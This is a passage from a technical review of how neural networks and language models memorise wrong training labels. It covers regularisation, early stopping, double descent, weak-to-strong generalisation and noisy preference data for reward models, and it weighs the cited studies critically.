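where $f(x_i)$ is the prediction, $w$ holds the weights and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The shared weight helps with 999 examples at once, so the penalty hardly affects it and it ends up close to 1. To fit the wrong label exactly, the model would need a weight of about $-2$ on a feature that helps with only one example. With $\lambda=0.5$, that weight reaches $-1.33$ and the prediction is $-0.33$, so the model has memorised the error. With $\lambda=5$, the weight reaches only $-0.33$ and the prediction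 is $0.66$, which gives the true class. The change happens at a $\lambda$ of about 1. Weight decay would override a correct label on a very unusual example in the same way.

Dropout has a similar effect without an explicit penalty. It switches off each unit with probability $q$ during training and multiplies the output of the others by $1/(1-q)$ to compensate. A contribution of $v$ from a single unit then becomes either 0 or $v/(1-q)$, which adds $v^2q/(1-q)$ to the expected squared error. For the weight that stores the wrong label, a dropout rate of 0.5 adds as much to the loss as $\lambda=1$, and a rate of 0.9 as much as $\lambda=9$. Spreading the contribution evenly over 100 units would make the added error 100 times smaller. Using that many units is worthwhile for a pattern that thousands of examples share, but it takes a lot of capacity for a single label.

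### Dropout and its rivals on random labels

Arpit and colleagues compared regularisers by training small convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, once with the real labels and once with entirely random labels. They varied the dropout rate from 0 to 0.9. They also tried dropout on the input pixels, random noise added to the inputs or the hidden units, weight decay from 0 to 1, and dropout combined with adversarial training, which trains the network on images altered slightly to mislead it. They trained a separate network for each setting and, for each regulariser, plotted training accuracy on the random labels against the best validation accuracy on the real ones. An ideal regulariser would lower accuracy on the random labels without changing validation accuracy on the real ones.

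Dropout came closest to this ideal, especially when combined with adversarial training. However, no network in this comparison trained on a mixture of real and random labels, so the result does not show which dropout rate would stop a network from fitting 20% wrong labels while it learns from the other 80%.

Zhang and colleagues had earlier found that regularisation often fails to prevent memorisation. Without regularisation, their Inception network fitted 95.2% of random ImageNet labels. It still fitted 87.8% with weight decay and 91.2% with both weight decay and dropout. With weight decay on CIFAR-10, Inception and the fully connected networks still fitted random labels perfectly, but AlexNet failed to converge.

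Zhang and colleagues also trained networks on the real labels with and without regularisation. For Inception on ImageNet, turning off weight decay, dropout and data augmentation (random changes to the training images) lowered test accuracy from 77.8% to 59.8%, still far above the 0.1% expected from guessing. With augmentation alone, accuracy was 73.0%. On CIFAR-10, weight decay changed test accuracy by about one point or less in most of the networks. They concluded that explicit regularisation can improve predictions but is neither necessary nor sufficient for good ones.

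The two studies are compatible because they address different questions. Zhang and colleagues mostly used regularisers at ordinary strengths, to test whether they explain why networks predict well. Arpit and colleagues tried a wide range of strengths and measured how far each regulariser could suppress memorisation. In the linear example, weight decay stops the model from memorising the error at $\lambda=5$ but not at $\lambda=0.5$. AlexNet's failure to converge also shows that the same kind of regulariser can prevent one network from fitting random labels but not another.

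### Penalising memorisation directly

*Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* tests a regulariser that targets memorisation, unlike dropout and weight decay, which act on everything a network learns. Every training image gets a second, random label, and an extra output layer is trained to predict it from the network's internal features. The rest of the network is penalised when this layer succeeds, which discourages features that identify individual images.

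The test with wrong labels used a vision transformer on ImageNet with 10% label noise. With the penalty, the network fitted fewer of the wrong labels in the training set, while its accuracy on correctly labelled training images stayed high. Test accuracy improved substantially. Dropout, weight decay and label smoothing, which trains a network towards less confident predictions, brought similar improvements, and strong weight decay reduced the fit to wrong labels almost to zero. The new penalty is therefore more useful for studying memorisation than for improving predictions.

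Suppressing memorisation helped on some datasets but not others. Without added noise, the penalty raised test accuracy on the full ImageNet by 1.5 points, to 68.5%, but gave no improvement on small subsets of ImageNet and lowered accuracy on CIFAR-100. On a version of ImageNet with few images in some classes, a strong penalty stopped the network from learning classes with fewer than 80 training images. This fits Feldman's argument that learners need to memorise rare examples. Part of the drop on CIFAR-100 occurred because some of its test images duplicate training images, so memorising the training set raises test accuracy.

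### Why correct labels usually come first

Training time can separate right labels from wrong ones because of how gradients change during training. With cross-entropy loss, an example pushes the network towards its given label in proportion to $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability the network currently assigns to that label.

For example, a training set might contain 1,000 pictures of dogs, with 600 labelled "dog" and the other 400 spread evenly over nine wrong classes. The network initially gives each of the ten classes a probability of 10%, so each picture's gradient raises the score of its labelled class with the same strength, 0.9. Because 600 pictures raise the score for "dog" and only about 44 raise the score for each wrong class, the network learns to call all the pictures dogs, including the mislabelled ones.

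Suppose the network now gives "dog" a probability of 60% and each wrong class 4.4%, matching each label's share of the data. Each correctly labelled picture now pushes with a force of 0.4 and each mislabelled one with 0.96, so the wrong labels have a total push of 382, compared with 240 for the correct ones. The features that all dogs share cannot reduce the loss further, so the network starts to use details that distinguish one picture from another. As the probability of "dog" on the correctly labelled pictures approaches 100%, their push vanishes, and the remaining training mostly fits the wrong labels.

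Liu and colleagues observed this sequence in a ResNet34 trained on CIFAR-10 with 40% of the labels flipped at random. The network first predicted the true labels of many mislabelled images and later memorised the wrong labels. When Arpit and colleagues replaced between 20% and 80% of the labels in MNIST and CIFAR-10 with random ones, validation accuracy peaked before the networks had fitted most of the training set. They also measured the share of validation images for which a tiny change to the pixels could change the predicted class. This share rose sharply as the networks began to fit the noise, which suggests that the boundaries between the predicted classes were becoming more complex.

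Early learning does not require a deep network. Liu and colleagues proved that it occurs in a linear classifier. Their two classes are Gaussian clouds in $p$ dimensions, centred at $v$ and $-v$, and a random label replaces each true label with probability $\Delta$. Since half of these replacements happen to be correct, the noise rate is $\Delta/2$. If the clouds are narrow enough and $p/n$ lies between $1-\Delta/2$ and 1, where $n$ is the number of examples, then with high probability training has two phases:

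- Up to some time $T$, the updates point largely along $v$, the direction that separates the true classes. At $T$, the classifier predicts the true labels of mislabelled examples more accurately than it did at the start. Meanwhile, the push from correctly labelled examples shrinks and the push from mislabelled ones grows.
- As training continues without limit, the classifier memorises every wrong label. It does this using directions at right angles to $v$, which are numerous enough to tell individual examples apart.

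### Holding on to early predictions

Liu and colleagues used this result to design early-learning regularisation. For each example $i$, the method keeps a running average $t_i$ of the probabilities that the network has predicted so far. It then adds a term to the cross-entropy loss:

$$L=L_{\text{CE}}+\frac{\lambda}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\big(1-\langle p_i,t_i\rangle\big).$$

Here $p_i$ holds the current probabilities, and the inner product $\langle p_i,t_i\rangle$ is large when the current and earlier predictions both give high probability to the same class. The logarithm then becomes strongly negative, which lowers the loss. If the early predictions were right, the added term keeps pushing correctly labelled examples towards the true class after the cross-entropy gradient has faded, and it counteracts the push towards the wrong label on mislabelled examples.

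The table compares test accuracy with ordinary training and with the basic form of the method. Clothing1M is a set of a million pictures from shopping websites, labelled using the surrounding text.

| Dataset and noise | Ordinary training | Early-learning regularisation |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 40% symmetric | 81.9% | 89.2% |
| CIFAR-10, 80% symmetric | 53.8% | 73.9% |
| CIFAR-10, 40% asymmetric | 80.1% | 90.1% |
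| CIFAR-100, 40% symmetric | 48.2% | 68.3% |
| CIFAR-100, 40% asymmetric | 42.7% | 73.3% |
| Clothing1M, about 38.5% natural | 69.1% | 72.9% |

The gain was about 4 points on natural errors and 7 to 31 points on artificial ones. The datasets and networks also differ, so noise type may not be the only cause. But the method can only preserve what the network predicted early in training, and if most pictures of a certain kind carry the same wrong label, those predictions include it.

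### Stopping early

Early stopping is a simpler way to use the same effect. It keeps the version of the network that predicted held-out data best during training. In Zhang and colleagues' ImageNet runs with the original labels, early stopping could have raised test accuracy from 59.8% to 63.2% without any regularisation, and from 67.2% to 72.6% with weight decay alone. They saw no benefit on CIFAR-10. The ImageNet figures are slightly optimistic because the same test data determined both the stopping point and the score.

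Early stopping can use held-out data with noisy labels. *Noisy Early Stopping for Noisy Labels* (2024) gives conditions under which the model with the lowest error on noisy labels also has the lowest error on clean ones. Under symmetric noise, for example, the model that is more accurate on clean labels also scores better on noisy labels on average. The method needs enough data to set some aside, and stopping early also gives the model less time to learn rare but correctly labelled examples.

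A typical stopping rule ends training when held-out performance has not improved for a set number of passes through the data, called the patience. This works if performance rises to a single peak and then declines, but with noisy labels performance sometimes has two peaks.

### Double descent over training time

Nakkiran and colleagues also tracked test error during training in their ResNet18s with 20% label noise. In the smallest networks, which never came close to fitting the training set, test error fell throughout. In medium-sized networks that could only just fit it, test error fell and then rose, so stopping early worked best. In large networks, it fell, rose as they approached interpolation, and then fell again. They explained this with effective model complexity, which increases during training as a network becomes able to fit more examples. A large network can therefore pass through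 the interpolation threshold during a single run. Stopping each network at its lowest test error also tended to remove the peak in test error across widths.

In *When and how epochwise double descent happens*, Stephenson and Lee (2021) varied the noise rate more finely, from 0% to 10%, and averaged ten runs for each setting. They found no double descent over training time at any width when less than 2.5% of the labels were noisy. At 2.5%, the wider networks showed a small bump in test error, about as large as the random fluctuations. The standard ResNet18 had its lowest test error at the end of training with 2.5% to 5% noise, and a wider network did so with 2.5% to 7.5% noise. At 10%, both networks showed strong double descent, but the first minimum was lower than the second.

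Early stopping is therefore most likely to go wrong at a low, nonzero noise rate, which many real datasets may have. *Noisy Early Stopping for Noisy Labels* also warns that at about 5% noise the second peak in accuracy can be higher than the first, and recommends a long patience. The exact limits depend on the training procedure. Nakkiran and colleagues found that the second minimum was lower than the first in some runs with 10% noise, whereas Stephenson and Lee found that it was higher. Their optimisers differed, which may explain the disagreement. If computing time allows, it is safer to save the network at regular intervals, train well past the first peak, and compare the saved versions on held-out data.

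### Why the error can fall twice

Heckel and Yilmaz (2020), in *Early Stopping in Deep Networks*, proposed that a network learns some parts of a task faster than others, and that each part has its own best stopping time. In linear regression with far more examples than features, the share of feature $i$'s weight that the model has still to learn after $t$ steps is about $r_i=(1-\eta_i\sigma_i^2)^t$, where $\eta_i$ is the step size and $\sigma_i^2$ the feature's variance. The feature then adds approximately

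$$r_i^2\,\theta_i^2\,\sigma_i^2+(1-r_i)^2\,\frac{\sigma^2}{n}$$

to the prediction error. Here $\theta_i$ is the feature's true weight, $n$ the number of examples and $\sigma^2$ the variance of the label noise. The first term is the part of the pattern that the model has not yet learned, and it shrinks with training. The second is the noise that the model has fitted so far, and it grows.

The table applies this formula to two features from their illustration. The first has a standard deviation of 1 and a weight of 1.5, and the second has a standard deviation of 0.15 and a weight of 10. For both, the step size is 0.05 and $\sigma^2/n$ is 2.

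| Steps | Error from fast feature | Error from slow feature | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.25 | 2.25 | 4.50 |
| 16 | 1.06 | 2.17 | 3.23 |
| 75 | 1.92 | 1.91 | 3.83 |
| 670 | 2.00 | 1.06 | 3.06 |
| No limit | 2.00 | 2.00 | 4.00 |

The total falls, rises while the fast feature fits noise, and falls again as the model learns the slow one. If $\sigma^2/n$ is only 0.5, the rise in the middle disappears, because the slow feature improves faster than the fast one deteriorates. Double descent therefore also requires a minimum amount of noise in this simple model. A larger step size for the slow feature would bring both minima to the same point and lower the best achievable total from 3.06 to 2.12. Heckel and Yilmaz similarly adjusted the step sizes of different layers in two convolutional networks, which removed the double descent and improved the result of early stopping.

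Stephenson and Lee give a related explanation, in which label noise mainly affects the features the network learns quickly, while those it learns more slowly remain informative. When they removed fine detail from the CIFAR-10 images, the double descent disappeared, but the networks also predicted less well. They then took networks from different points in training and replaced the last layer's weights with an approximation of their eventual values. This removed the double descent at every noise rate from 0% to 40%, and test error was no higher than under standard training. They consider this a counterexample to the effective model complexity explanation, because the procedure still goes from fitting too few examples to fitting them all.

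*Double Descent Optimization Pattern and Aliasing* (2021) reports that double descent over training time appears only if the test labels are also noisy. This conflicts with the results of Nakkiran and colleagues and of Stephenson and Lee, who observed it with clean test labels. The paper also reports that the pattern appeared with small, noisy training sets and low learning rates, and that a higher learning rate could hide it. These observations are easier to reconcile with the other researchers' work.

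### When wrong labels are fitted first

Liu and Lu found the opposite of early learning when they trained networks to add numbers modulo 113. At the very start of training, accuracy on the mislabelled sums, measured against their wrong labels, rose faster than accuracy on the correctly labelled sums. This happened in small and large networks and with several optimisers. The gap was wider when the noise rate was lower.

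They trained with full batches, so every update used the entire training set. In their explanation, the combined update reduces the loss on both groups, but the mislabelled group is small, so each of its examples can improve more. They expect small batches to weaken or remove this effect, because each update contains different wrong labels and a change that helps fit one batch seldom helps with the next. Most of the image experiments that show early learning used small batches.

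To test whether the effect extends beyond arithmetic, Liu and Lu trained a three-layer network on MNIST with full batches.

| Updates | Noise rate | Match with wrong labels | Match with correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 10.9% | 2.9% |
| 1 | 20% | 10.8% | 2.9% |
| 2 | 5% | 6.5% | 46.3% |
| 2 | 20% | 5.7% | 48.1% |

These figures are weak evidence that the network fitted wrong labels first. After one update, it misclassified 97% of the correctly labelled digits, which is worse than random guessing. If it misidentified the mislabelled digits equally often, and the wrong labels were spread evenly over nine classes, its predictions would match the wrong labels by chance $97\%/9\approx10.8\%$ of the time. The same calculation gives about 6% after the second update. We would therefore expect these MNIST results from a network that had memorised nothing.

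Chance cannot explain the arithmetic results in this way, because a random answer out of 113 is right less than 1% of the time. The structure of the task may explain them. Correctly labelled pictures of dogs make each other's labels easier to fit, whereas $3+5=8$ gets no such support from other correct sums, because none of them links a first number of 3 to the answer 8. But if $3+5$ is mislabelled as 20, the correct example $3+17=20$ also links 3 to 20. A network that has so far learned only which answers go with each number would therefore fit the wrong label more easily. This would also account for the wider gap at lower noise rates, where more of the other sums are correct. Repeating the arithmetic experiment with small batches, and the image experiments with full batches, would help to separate the two explanations.

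The networks quickly fitted all their training labels, but accuracy on new sums improved only much later, in runs of 200,000 passes. Early stopping would therefore fail on this task, whatever caused the delay. Early-learning regularisation would also have little to preserve, because the early predictions were unreliable.

A network that had memorised every wrong label could still contain the correct rule. In networks trained on modular addition, Liu and Lu split each hidden unit's weights into waves of different frequencies and kept only the strongest wave. With 80% label noise, the filtered network solved new sums almost perfectly, while the discarded frequencies held most of the memorised errors. In a transformer, a similar filter reduced the fit to wrong labels from 100% to 36.8% and raised test accuracy from 76.8% to 87.8%. Removing whole units helped much less, because the rule and the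 memorised errors were spread across the same units. The filter works because modular addition has a known periodic structure, which photographs of dogs and cats lack.

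## Experiments on language models trained with wrong answers

A language model predicts text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Developers pretrain it on a huge body of text and then fine-tune it on a much smaller set of examples for a particular task. A model with 7 billion parameters and 10,000 fine-tuning examples has 700,000 parameters per example, compared with about 200 per image for the network that Wen, Teng and Zhang trained on CIFAR-10. It has ample capacity to store every wrong answer. But it may also have learned much of what it needs to answer correctly during pretraining, an advantage that an image classifier trained from scratch lacks.

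### Right answers first, memorised ones later

Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025), in *Reason to Rote*, trained small transformers from scratch, so that pretraining could not supply the answers. One task was to add two numbers between 1000 and 4999, with 40,000 sums for training and 10,000 for validation. They gave 2%, 5% or 10% of the training sums a random answer that was wrong in every digit. The other was to answer questions such as "Who is the crush of the mentor of Adam?" by combining two facts from the training text: Adam's mentor is Drew, and Drew has a crush on Helen. They gave 5% or 10% of the 6,400 training questions a randomly chosen person as the answer.

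The main results are for 5% noise and concern only the first token of each answer, which for a sum is the thousands digit. By step 4,000 of 12,000, the addition model gave the true digit for almost all of the 2,000 mislabelled sums, although their true answers were not in its training data. After about step 5,000 it began to switch to the wrong digits, and by the end it had memorised nearly all of them, while its accuracy on new sums was still almost perfect. The question-answering model went through the same two stages, but less clearly. Most image classifiers follow this order too, but Liu and Lu found the reverse for modular addition.

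The memorising model still computed much of the true answer. Du and colleagues decoded each layer's internal state as if it were the final layer's. On mislabelled sums, the second-to-last layer gave the true digit about 50% of the time and the wrong digit from the training label about 10%. At the last layer, these figures were about 0% and 100%. When the researchers appended the true first digit to a memorised sum, the model completed the rest of the true answer almost perfectly.

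Memorisation also depended on the reasoning steps. In the question-answering task, erasing the traces of the intermediate person (Drew, in the example) made the model worse at recalling memorised wrong answers, although recalling them does not logically require knowing who Drew is. In the addition task, the researchers traced memorisation to small changes in individual neurons. For 3536 + 4028, recorded as 6108 instead of 7564, the most influential neuron's activation fell from 2.07 before memorisation to 0.18 after it, while its response to most other sums hardly changed. Restoring the earlier activations sharply reduced memorisation and had little effect on new sums. The model had therefore kept its working method and added the wrong answers as narrow exceptions, which helps to explain why they did so little harm.

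Model size affected memorisation and accuracy on new questions differently. An addition model with four layers and a width of 256 memorised every wrong answer, but one with eight layers and a width of 128 could not. Du and colleagues conclude that wider models memorise better. However, in a standard transformer the wider model would have about twice as many parameters, so the comparison does not separate width from total size. The two-step questions needed a larger model, because four layers of width 256 reached only 68% validation accuracy with 10% noise. A half-billion-parameter model with the design of Qwen2.5-0.5B also computed the correct sums in its early layers and overwrote them in later ones. The researchers trained this model from scratch too, so the experiments do not show what pretraining changes. They expect accuracy on new questions to fall at noise rates well above 10%.

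### Fine-tuning on wrong answers

*Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) used three pretrained models and much higher noise rates. The researchers reversed the labels of reviews in a sentiment task and replaced answers in a reading task with answers to other questions. The table gives accuracy for the sentiment task and F1 for the reading task, on correctly labelled test data.

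| Task | Model | 0% noise | 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | GPT-2 (124 million parameters) | 91.3 | 90.7 | 88.8 | 75.5 |
| Sentiment | Qwen2 (0.5 billion) | 94.4 | 90.7 | 81.6 | 57.7 |
| Sentiment | Llama-2 (7 billion) | 94.1 | 91.6 | 95.1 | 85.1 |
| Reading | GPT-2 | 35.5 | 33.7 | 32.6 | 31.6 |
| Reading | Qwen2 | 68.0 | 60.9 | 51.9 | 49.7 |
| Reading | Llama-2 | 85.7 | 79.0 | 52.2 | 73.9 |

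With 20% of the labels wrong, sentiment accuracy fell by less than 4 points in every model. At 40%, it fell by 9 to 37 points. According to the paper, noise hurt smaller models more on sentiment and translation, and larger models more on reading. The evidence for this is weak. The middle-sized model did worst on sentiment, and GPT-2's reading score was low to begin with, so it could not fall far. Llama-2's reading score was 22 points higher at 40% noise than at 30%, which suggests large differences between runs. The models also come from different families, so they differ in more than size.

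The experiments used low-rank adaptation to fine-tune Qwen2 and Llama-2. This method trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights fixed, which should reduce effective capacity. The paper cites earlier work in which such methods resisted label noise better than full fine-tuning, but its own test found no such benefit. With 40% noise on the sentiment task, GPT-2 scored 73.9% with low-rank adaptation and 75.5% with full fine-tuning.

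Some wrong answers do far more damage than random ones. *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?* (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on data with increasing shares of incorrect content. At 10% incorrect content, technical performance and safety dropped sharply, and dangerous responses increased especially fast when the errors were subtle. Plausible errors may do more damage because they reinforce one another instead of canceling out as random errors would. But the paper compares these results with GPT-4o before fine-tuning, so the fine-tuning itself may account for part of the drop.

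In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own solution to a maths problem and receives a reward if the final answer matches the label. In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025), this still worked well when 60% of the labels were wrong. At 90%, with about 120 correct labels and 1,100 wrong ones, the model did worse than one trained on a single correct example. The method probably tolerates noise because the model rarely produces a randomly altered answer, so most wrong labels never lead to a reward. Ordinary fine-tuning would push the model towards each of them. If a wrong label matched one of the model's common mistakes, however, reinforcement learning would reward that mistake.

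### Learning from a weaker model's labels

A weaker model's mistakes follow patterns in the inputs, so they resemble human errors more than random flips do. Researchers use weak models to imitate a future problem, in which people supervise systems more capable than themselves. In the original study, OpenAI's *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), a small fine-tuned model labelled new data and a larger pretrained model learned from those labels. The study measured success by the performance gap recovered:

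$$\text{PGR}=\frac{\text{student}-\text{supervisor}}{\text{student trained on true labels}-\text{supervisor}}.$$

A PGR of 0 means the student is no better than its supervisor, and a PGR of 1 means it does as well as it would have with true labels. Across 22 language tasks, PGR was often above 0.5 for the largest students. It was about 0.1 for models trained to predict which of several chatbot responses people prefer. On chess puzzles, PGR fell as student size increased.

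PGR does not reveal how often a student copies its supervisor's errors. Suppose that, on new inputs in a two-class task, the supervisor is right with probability $a$. The student agrees with it on a share $q$ of the inputs it gets right and a share $c$ of those it gets wrong. Then

$$\text{student accuracy}=a\,q+(1-a)(1-c).$$

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) gives the example of a student that reaches 75% accuracy with a supervisor that has 70%. If the student is right on 95% of the inputs its supervisor gets right ($q = 0.95$), it copies about 72% of the supervisor's errors ($c \approx 0.72$). The copying rate $c$ differs from the memorised fraction because it is measured on new inputs, where the student can repeat an error only if it has learned the pattern behind it.

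In the 2023 experiments, the rate at which students agreed with their supervisors was often noticeably higher than the supervisors' accuracy, which is possible only if the students copied some errors. Larger students copied fewer errors, even though they had more capacity and trained without early stopping. Few exact copying rates are available because the paper shows them only in graphs and later studies mostly report accuracy or performance gap recovered (PGR).

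*Trust Functions* (Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi, 2026) gives more recent results for different size gaps between supervisor and student. The smallest models in the experiments, OLMo2-1B and Qwen3-0.6B, labelled multiple-choice questions for larger students from the same family. They answered only 43% and 53% of test questions correctly, so around half of the labels they gave the students were probably wrong. The table gives the students' accuracy.

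| Student | No fine-tuning | Weak labels | Filtered weak labels | True labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-1B | 43.1 | 49.0 | 50.5 | 49.6 |
| OLMo2-7B | 65.1 | 69.3 | 73.7 | 73.8 |
| OLMo2-13B | 73.8 | 74.7 | 80.9 | 81.2 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 52.6 | 59.2 | 61.6 | 61.9 |
| Qwen3-4B | 72.0 | 78.5 | 80.0 | 80.6 |
| Qwen3-14B | 79.4 | 86.0 | 87.1 | 87.0 |

Unfiltered weak labels improved every student. In the OLMo2 family, the smallest student improved 91% as much with weak labels as with true ones, but the largest improved only 12% as much. The Qwen3 family had no such decline, so a wider size gap does not always make weak labels less useful. Reinforcement learning again worked well despite wrong answers. Qwen3-1.7B solved about 4% of a set of competition problems. Training Qwen3-8B on the smaller model's answers raised its accuracy on those problems from 18.9% to 26.0%, compared with 27.4% when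 it was trained on true answers.

Pretraining helps explain why students outperform their supervisors. In *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) took hundreds of checkpoints from the pretraining of two models with about 7 billion parameters each. They trained only a final linear layer on each checkpoint, using preference labels from a 1-billion-parameter supervisor. The earliest checkpoints, including about the first 15 of 154 for one model, failed to beat the supervisor. Later checkpoints beat it, and their accuracy then levelled off. The models' size did not change, so the improvement must have come from what they had learned in pretraining.

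Student models do not always outperform their supervisors, even with pretraining. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), a stronger classifier trained on weak labels for whole documents was consistently worse than the weak one, whereas training on labels for individual tokens produced a better classifier. In *Accuracy Is Not Value*, Li and Cai (2026) prove for linear students that a supervisor's value depends not only on its accuracy but also on which of its errors the student inherits.

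### Early stopping, confidence and filtering

In the 2023 study, when the gap between the models was large, accuracy often rose and then fell before the student had finished its first pass through the training data. The student was therefore learning the supervisor's pattern of errors rather than memorising repeated examples, so this kind of overfitting directly harms predictions on new inputs. Yao and colleagues saw a similar drift back towards the supervisor's errors in long runs on synthetic data.

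Early stopping helps, but choosing the right moment is difficult. Stopping at the point with the best accuracy on true labels raised PGR on the language tasks by about 15 percentage points. Using weak labels to choose the stopping point gave only about a third of that gain. Held-out labels from the same supervisor contain the same patterns of error, so a student that copies those errors scores well on them. With symmetric noise, though, noisy held-out labels still favour the more accurate model on average. Early stopping is also an incomplete remedy, since *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) proves that, in its regression setting, brief training on weak labels does not recover the true function even with unlimited data.

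The 2023 study also added a confidence term to the loss, which rewards the student for committing to its own predictions:

$$L=(1-\alpha)\,\text{CE}(f,f_w)+\alpha\,\text{CE}(f,\hat f).$$

Here CE is cross-entropy, $f$ holds the student's predicted probabilities, $f_w$ is the supervisor's label, $\hat f$ is the student's current prediction turned into a definite class, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between $f_w$ and $\hat f$. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this loss raised median PGR from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8, and students copied fewer errors. It slightly worsened results for small students. EleutherAI, a research group, later tested it with a student of 8 billion parameters and a supervisor of half a billion. Results improved on 16 of 21 datasets, but the average gain was not statistically significant ($p=0.135$). The evidence for a large benefit is therefore strongest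 when the student is far larger than the supervisor.

Filtering out suspect labels has given mixed results. EleutherAI removed the 10% of labels that disagreed most with simple classifiers built on the student's internal states, and the students did worse than with ordinary training. The filter Uzunoğlu and colleagues used in *Trust Functions* brought most students close to the results of training on true labels. The results probably differ because the *Trust Functions* filter was trained on true labels from another dataset, while EleutherAI's classifiers learned from the weak labels themselves.

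Agreement among a supervisor's answers can also identify reliable labels. Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?*, sampled ten answers per maths question from Llama 3 8B and kept the questions on which enough of them agreed. For a 70-billion-parameter student on school-level problems, PGR rose from 0.07 to 0.99. Accuracy rose only 5 points, from 75.2% to 80.3%, as the reported figures imply that supervisor and ceiling were less than 6 points apart. Stricter filtering eventually lowered performance, probably because it left fewer hard questions and fewer questions on some topics, such as counting and probability. Having the improved student answer the discarded questions recovered some of the loss.

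Strong results on one dataset may not transfer. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, had AI agents search for better ways to train a 4-billion-parameter student on chat preferences. The best of four existing methods, tuned by people, reached a PGR of 0.23, while the agents' best method reached 0.97. The researchers then tried another of the agents' methods, which had scored 0.78, on one of Anthropic's production models. The improvement of 0.5 points was within measurement noise.

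### Errors in human preference data

Developers often use human preferences to train a reward model, which scores a language model's responses to guide its further training. Preferences are partly a matter of opinion, so their noise rate is hard to define, let alone measure. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, estimated it with Cleanlab, a program that uses a trained classifier's predictions to flag labels that may be wrong.

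| Dataset | Source of labels | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | People and language models | 1.4% |
| HelpSteer | People | 3.6% |
| UltraFeedback | Language model | 6.1% |
| HH-RLHF | People | 39.0% |
| SHP | People | 47.8% |

The two highest figures are probably not true error rates, because Cleanlab also flags correct labels that its classifier cannot predict. In HH-RLHF, people chose the better of two responses, so a mediocre response could be chosen over a worse one. If the classifier rated each response separately, as the paper's reward models do, its predictions would often contradict correct choices. People would have to recheck a sample of the flagged labels to find out how many are wrong.

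Pan and colleagues argue that noisy preferences force a reward model to memorise errors, because the expected loss mixes the loss on true labels with the loss on wrong ones. *CleanRM* (2026) makes a similar argument and proposes adding a few clean labels. But the mixture alone does not show that the model memorises errors. If a label is wrong with probability 30%, the prediction that minimises the expected loss still gives the true label a probability of 70%. A model goes wrong when it fits individual labels in a finite dataset, or when most labels for some kind of response are wrong.

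Experiments with added noise suggest that reward models tolerate random errors fairly well. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), accuracy on a standard benchmark fell from 84.3% to 75.7% when half the training labels were random, and to 53.2%, close to guessing, when all of them were. Some random labels are right by chance, so the share of wrong labels was smaller than the share of random ones.

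One remedy corrects the loss for a known noise rate. Let $L$ be the loss on a pair of responses as labelled and $L'$ the loss with the preference reversed. If each label is flipped with probability $\epsilon$, the corrected loss is

$$L_{\text{robust}}=\frac{(1-\epsilon)L-\epsilon L'}{1-2\epsilon}.$$

The average of this over the possible flips equals the loss on the true label. At $\epsilon=0.1$ the weights on $L$ and $L'$ are 1.125 and −0.125, but at $\epsilon=0.4$ they are 3 and −2, so chance differences between examples have a much larger effect. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) says that values of $\epsilon$ from 0.05 to 0.2 cover most real annotation noise. The formula assumes the same error rate for every pair, but people surely make more mistakes on close comparisons.

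Pan and colleagues leave out a fixed share of examples, those whose labels conflict most with the model's predictions for similar responses. They flipped labels in the three datasets with the lowest estimated noise and compared 17 methods, including ordinary training and their own. Mean squared error on PKU-SafeRLHF was 0.089 with ordinary training, 0.083 with a correction based on estimated flip rates, 0.062 with the best existing method and 0.057 with theirs. Changing the training method also helped more than using a larger model. Replacing the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 with the 72-billion-parameter version reduced the error from 0.087 to 0.078 under ordinary training, while their method reduced it to 0.066 with the smaller version. The method works best when the share left out is close to the noise rate, which users would have to estimate, and it may fail if the errors are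 systematic.

These reward models were small networks trained on fixed representations from a language model, so the results may not hold when the whole language model is trained. Also, higher test error is only indirect evidence of memorisation. A direct test would measure the memorised fraction on preference labels that people had rechecked.

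## Evidence from datasets with natural labelling errors

People have rechecked far more image labels than preference labels, especially in ImageNet's validation set. Many of the errors they found are systematic, so a model can learn them and repeat them on new images, as student models do with the errors of a weak supervisor.

### Errors that a model can learn

In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) found an ImageNet picture of a sidewinder labelled as a Saharan horned viper. The two species look almost identical to non-experts. Suppose that 30% of the sidewinders in a dataset have this wrong label. If the errors are random, nothing in a new picture indicates whether its label will be wrong, so the best prediction is always "sidewinder". But if annotators mislabel exactly the sidewinders that lie on bare sand, a model can learn to predict "horned viper" for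 those pictures. On new sidewinders labelled the same way, a small network that misses this cue would match 70% of the given labels and 100% of the true ones. A large network that learns it would match 100% of the given labels and 70% of the true ones. Test accuracy measured against the given labels would therefore favour the large network, although it identifies fewer snakes correctly.

Human labels for CIFAR-10 contain errors of this kind. *Robust Testing for Deep Learning using Human Label Noise* (2024) estimated Feldman's memorisation score for one crowd worker's label per image. Some wrong labels had low scores because the model would have predicted them even without training on those images. These labels occurred in tight groups of similar images, such as a group of deer that workers often labelled as horses. When the noise was artificial but had the same error rates between classes,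 a larger share of the wrong labels had low scores. However, a score is also low when the model never fits the label, so a low score alone does not show that the model has learned the error as a pattern.

Learnable errors also make a dataset look cleaner than it is. *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (2026) estimated noise rates from a trained model without labels known to be correct. On CIFAR-100 with 60% symmetric noise, the estimates were about 56%. On human labels for the same images, the estimates were about 19%, although 41% of those labels were wrong. Ambiguous images may explain part of this gap, since Wei and colleagues observed that CIFAR-100 images can fit more than one class.

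Symmetric noise is still adequate for some purposes. *LARP* (2025), a study of how to filter one training set for several models, reports similar results on CIFAR-10 with symmetric noise and with human labels.

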